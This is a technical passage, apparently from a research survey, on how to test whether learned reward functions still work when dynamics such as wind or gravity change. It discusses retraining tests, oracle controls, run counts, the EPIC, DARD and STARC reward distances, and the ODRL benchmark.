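No published experiment directly compares learning a reward under several wind conditions with regularising a reward learned under a single condition. The two methods address different problems, so a higher score for one wouldn't make the other unnecessary.

A penalty can't supply information that is missing from the demonstrations. In the earlier example where no demonstration calls for a tilt, rewards with large and small penalties for tilting fit every group equally well, so the causal-invariance penalty doesn't favor either. If the learner knows about the wind, a few demonstrations in a crosswind would show that the penalty for tilting is small, because the teachers would lean into the wind.

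In Villin and colleagues' tests on small random problems, demonstrations from several sets of dynamics greatly improved IRL, although on the more uneven collection the learner also had to choose its environments well. CRED similarly did better than random winds. If a researcher can control the conditions during learning, well-chosen variety is therefore the better first step.

Varied demonstrations don't guarantee a reward that can train a policy from scratch, however. A neural network could fit the demonstrated flights in every wind and still give useless rewards to a tumbling lander, because no demonstration includes tumbling. A penalty may help here, as it seems to have done for the walker and hopper.

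The two approaches can also be combined. Ovinnikov and colleagues say that the groups in their penalty can be demonstrations from different dynamics, so the flights in each wind condition could form a group. A reward that explains the calm flights only because it overstates how bad tilting is would then fit the windy flights badly and be penalized. In their own robot and lander experiments, however, the demonstrations varied because of noise in the teacher's actions, not because of different dynamics.

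## What does a score on such a test measure?

The score in a retraining test is the true reward that the new policy collects. It can fall in wind because landing became harder, the policy trained badly, or the learned reward was wrong. Only the last is a fault in the reward learning.

### Splitting up a lost score

Suppose a policy trained on a learned reward scores 90 in calm air, and a new policy trained on the same reward in wind scores 60. An oracle policy scores 90 in calm air and 65 in wind. Wind therefore lowers the score by 25 points even with a perfect reward, so we can attribute only 5 of the 30 lost points to the learned reward.

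Even that figure is reliable only if both policies trained equally well. Suppose the 65 is an average of five oracle runs, four that scored 80 and one that failed and scored 5. If all five runs on the learned reward scored 60, a successful run scores 20 points lower with the learned reward, but the averages differ by only 5 because of the failed oracle run.

Training can also favour the learned reward. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) used a task in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They trained some policies on the true reward and others on a version with extra points for getting closer to the goal. These extra points can't change which policy is best, but the average score was 12.0 with them and 9.6 without, so the difference must come from training. An oracle policy's score is therefore not an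 upper limit, which may be why one of Baur and colleagues' learned rewards for the lander scored 115.7 on a scale where the oracle policy gets 100.

A learned reward can fail even in the environment where it was learned. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained state-only AIRL on the maze with the movable wall. The policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.4, close to the oracle's −5.2, but a policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward scored −27.3 in the same maze and −22.7 after the wall moved. Someone who tested only the altered maze might have wrongly attributed the low score to the wall's move. Fu and colleagues had much more success with the same algorithm in this maze, so the result may depend on implementation details.

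### What a sound test needs

Besides retraining in the unaltered task, a test needs four controls:

- **An oracle policy at every strength of the perturbation.** An oracle for calm air can't show how much harder the task is in wind.
- **A copied policy.** If behaviour cloning does as well as retraining, the change was too mild to show any advantage of learning a reward.
- **Enough training runs.** Averages of a few runs can differ by chance.
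- **One change at a time.** The experimenter can combine wind and gravity later, once the effect of each is clear.

Measuring a small gap between average scores can take many runs. When Yang trained policies on the true reward in mild wind, their success rates had a standard deviation of 26 points. If the scores in the invented example varied that much, the 5-point gap between two averages of ten runs would have a standard error of about 12 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take more than 200 runs of each kind.

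Baur and colleagues report that one lander run takes about 15 minutes on a machine with four processor cores, most of it spent retraining the policy. About 430 runs would take about 430 processor-hours, compared with roughly 270,000 for their final experiments. Larger robots would need more processor time.

### How the published tests compare

Papers also differ in what they compare a score with.

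| Study | Reference for a good score | Where the reference policy acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, disabled ant | Policy trained on the true reward | The disabled ant |
| Villin and colleagues | Best possible policy | Each new environment |
| Viano and colleagues, simulated robots | The teacher | The teacher's environment, which is also the test environment |
| Baur and colleagues | Policy trained on the true reward | The unaltered task |
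| Ovinnikov and colleagues | The teacher, listed beside unscaled scores | The unaltered robot |

The first two references account for how hard the altered task is. In the invented example, a score of 60 in wind is 92% of the oracle's score in wind, but only 67% of its score in calm air.

Baur and colleagues' lander test raised gravity and wind together, and its highest wind power, 25, is above the recommended maximum. Perhaps no policy can land reliably in such wind, and the paper gives no oracle score at that setting that would settle this. Two learned rewards can still be compared fairly in the same wind, because both policies face the same difficulty.

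A perturbation can make every reward look equally bad, as it does in the grid tasks. The agent has five actions, and with a probability of up to 80%, the perturbation replaces the chosen action with one of the other four. At 80%, all five actions are equally likely whatever the policy chooses, so every policy scores the same as a random one, including a policy trained on the true reward.

Baur and colleagues chose some settings using information that a real user wouldn't have, as Ovinnikov and colleagues did with their penalty strengths. According to the appendix, the rewards in the transfer tests were the best from searches of 125 to 200 trials each. For the lander, they ranked the trials by the average return of the retrained policies, which requires knowing the true reward. The search also tuned how those policies were trained. The appendix also implies that these lander rewards came from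 256 pieces of feedback in total, fewer than in the paper's main results.

Ovinnikov and colleagues altered one physical property at a time, but their tables omit oracle scores and include no scores for a copied policy on the altered robots. Five training runs per setting were also too few for some comparisons. On the ant with altered mass, the causal-invariance penalty scored 686 points higher than the smoothness penalty, but the standard error of that difference is about 820 if the reported spread is between runs. Even the teacher's score of 3,168 has a reported spread of 1,716.

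They also found that their penalty made no significant difference while the reward and policy were trained together. It helped only when they trained new policies on the frozen reward. Their tables cover only altered robots, so the benefit could come either from better transfer or from a reward that is easier to train on.

The teachers in these transfer tests were programs rather than people. Baur and colleagues, for example, generated comparisons with the same type of formula that their learner uses to interpret them. This is a reasonable way to check that an algorithm works, but it leaves out most of the ways people misjudge wind or friction. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be biased or inconsistent.

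### Comparing the rewards directly

If the experimenter knows the true reward, they can compare it with the learned one without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling a reward or adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), known as *potential shaping*, changes the reward but not the best policy.

Gleave and colleagues' *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, ignores both kinds of change. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

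C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state, drawn independently at random, and E is the average over these draws. The added terms cancel any shaping. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves, which gives the distance

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

D is 0 if the standard forms are perfectly correlated, 1 if they are exact opposites, and about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated.

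Suppose a craft is either in the air or on the pad, and γ is 0.5. Reward 1 gives a point for every step that ends on the pad. Reward 2 adds shaping, with Φ equal to 2 on the pad and 0 in the air.

| Move | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air to air | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Air to pad | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pad to air | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Pad to pad | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the second row of reward 2, the average reward is −1 for moves that start on the pad, 1 for moves that start in the air, and 0 overall. The standard form is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0, although the same distance formula applied to the original numbers gives 0.38.

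EPIC compares rewards without using the dynamics, so it can reveal differences that matter only when the dynamics change. Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards on a three-by-three grid that have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the best policy under one of the rewards accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. A retraining test without slipping would give both rewards the same score, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

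The distance also predicted results in the maze. Gleave and colleagues used random movements in the original maze to measure a distance of 0.07 for a reward learned from comparisons and 0.57 for state-only AIRL. After the wall moved, policies retrained on these rewards scored −5.0 and −22.7, respectively.

They also prove that the loss from using the wrong reward is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

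‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows if the chosen moves under-represent those that the best policies make. The bound holds under any dynamics for which K is finite, but it is loose. If every step is worth either 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.125, even when K is 1. Baur and colleagues report EPIC distances only for their grid tasks, where the lowest is 0.38. On one grid, the reward learned from all four kinds of feedback had a distance of 0.48 but still produced a perfect score, so a good score in the unaltered task is weak evidence that the reward is accurate.

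### Moves that can't happen

EPIC's independence from the dynamics has drawbacks. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that computing its standard form exactly requires the reward for every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Many of those transitions may also be physically impossible, and a learned reward can be arbitrary on them because the training data contained nothing similar.

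For example, suppose a craft moves along a row of five positions, at most one position per step, and the true reward is 1 for each step that ends at the last position. A learned reward is identical, except that it gives 10 for jumping straight from the first position to the last. No policy can make that jump, so every policy earns the same under both rewards. But with γ at 0.5 and all positions weighted equally, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.46.

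Wulfe and colleagues proposed the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance*, or DARD, to avoid this. DARD draws next states from a model of the dynamics instead of at random:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the craft could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The last term can still include an impossible move from S′ to S″, but the two states are never far apart. In the five-position example, they are at most three positions apart, so the calculation never includes the jump of four and the DARD distance is 0.

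Wulfe and colleagues trained policies on a reward that was correct for possible moves and random noise for impossible ones. The policies did about as well as the oracle policy, or better. On random movements from the two tasks, the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 and 0.53, and its DARD distance was 0 in both.

DARD also ranked learned rewards better than EPIC did on Reacher, the simulated arm. A policy trained on a reward fitted directly to numerical labels scored 82.3, while a policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored 32.8. EPIC put the second reward slightly closer to the true reward. DARD put the first closer, but the distances were 0.050 and 0.064, so a small difference in distance can go with a large difference in performance.

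DARD relies on the dynamics staying about the same. A distance calculated for calm air leaves out errors in states that a craft reaches only in wind. The experimenter can recalculate it with a model of the wind, but needs a new model for every new condition. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unreliable when all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, as often happens in robot tasks with short time steps. The lander simulation runs at 50 steps a second, so this could be a problem for most of the flight.

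A third option is STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and Abate used for their theorem about dynamics errors. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) designed these distances to ignore every difference that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged under a given set of dynamics. In the earlier engine example, two rewards were equally good when the engine had a 50% chance of leading to A and a 50% chance of leading to B. The STARC distance between them is zero at 50% but not at 51%, whereas the EPIC distance is above zero at every probability. The experimenter therefore has to calculate STARC separately for each wind condition.

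Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards on random problems with 32 states. The correlation between the distance separating two rewards and the loss from optimising the wrong one was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. But STARC is hard to estimate in continuous tasks. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9 instead of 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

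### Why passing every test isn't proof

A retraining test covers only the states that the trained policies visit. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach A, B or C, for a user who prefers them in that order. If the agent wrongly learns that C is better than B, it still goes to A and passes the test. The error appears only when A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

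More tests reduce this problem but can't remove it. Suppose we test the lander at every whole-number wind power up to 20, where holding still requires leaning at most 21 degrees. A learned reward with a huge false penalty for leaning more than 23 degrees could pass all these tests. At a wind power of 25 and normal gravity, holding still at the wind's peak requires leaning 26 degrees, and the false penalty would discourage the pilot from leaning that far. For any finite set of tests, we can invent a similar error in states that no tested policy reaches.

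Direct comparisons have the same weakness when they rely on samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a single point in the maze, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movements rarely reach that point, and the EPIC distance calculated from them was only 0.017. Policies trained on Mirage did very badly, with an average score of −30.4. When the researchers mixed random and expert movements, the sample covered more of the maze and the distance rose to 0.397.

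A finite set of tests can still support a statistical claim. If a reward works in all 100 randomly drawn wind conditions, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3% of conditions drawn the same way. This bound doesn't apply to winds stronger than those in the test range or to a robot with a damaged leg.

### A shared suite that supplies the reward

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for a related problem, in which a policy has to adapt to new dynamics but the reward is known. It has 80 locomotion tasks, based on the ant, hopper, half cheetah and walker. For each robot, the tasks set friction or gravity to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the normal level, restrict its joints, or change the size of its body parts. Another 18 tasks change the layout of a maze and 24 alter a robot hand, but no task in the benchmark adds wind.

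An algorithm gets plenty of experience in the original environment but little in the altered one. In the main comparison, it could take a million steps in the first and 100,000 in the second. The score is

100 × (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random)

where J is the policy's return in the altered environment. The benchmark supplies the random and expert returns for every task, so papers that use it can share a scale.

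Lyu and colleagues found that no algorithm did best on every kind of change, and that a larger change didn't always make a task harder. For example, almost all the methods they tried did well on an ant with the most restricted ankle joints. The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor substitute for an oracle score. Performance in the original environment also didn't reliably predict performance in the altered one.

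ODRL gives every algorithm the true reward, so it doesn't test reward learning. A researcher could adapt it by hiding that reward, learning one from expert recordings in the original environment, and retraining a policy on the learned reward in the altered environment.

Reward learning has some shared resources. The DERAIL tasks isolate particular faults, and Baur and colleagues cite Uni-RLHF, a benchmark suite for learning from several kinds of human feedback. But the main transfer studies discussed here didn't use a common set of altered tasks with a hidden reward. The disabled ant comes closest to a shared test, though later papers appear to have copied AIRL's score instead of running AIRL again.

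This makes scores from different papers hard to compare. In lunar lander, for instance, Ovinnikov and colleagues changed the wind power by about 1 and reported unscaled returns, while Baur and colleagues raised it to 25 and scaled their scores relative to calm air. The two groups also used different algorithms to retrain the policies. A higher score in one paper could therefore come from the reward, the wind, the training or the scaling.
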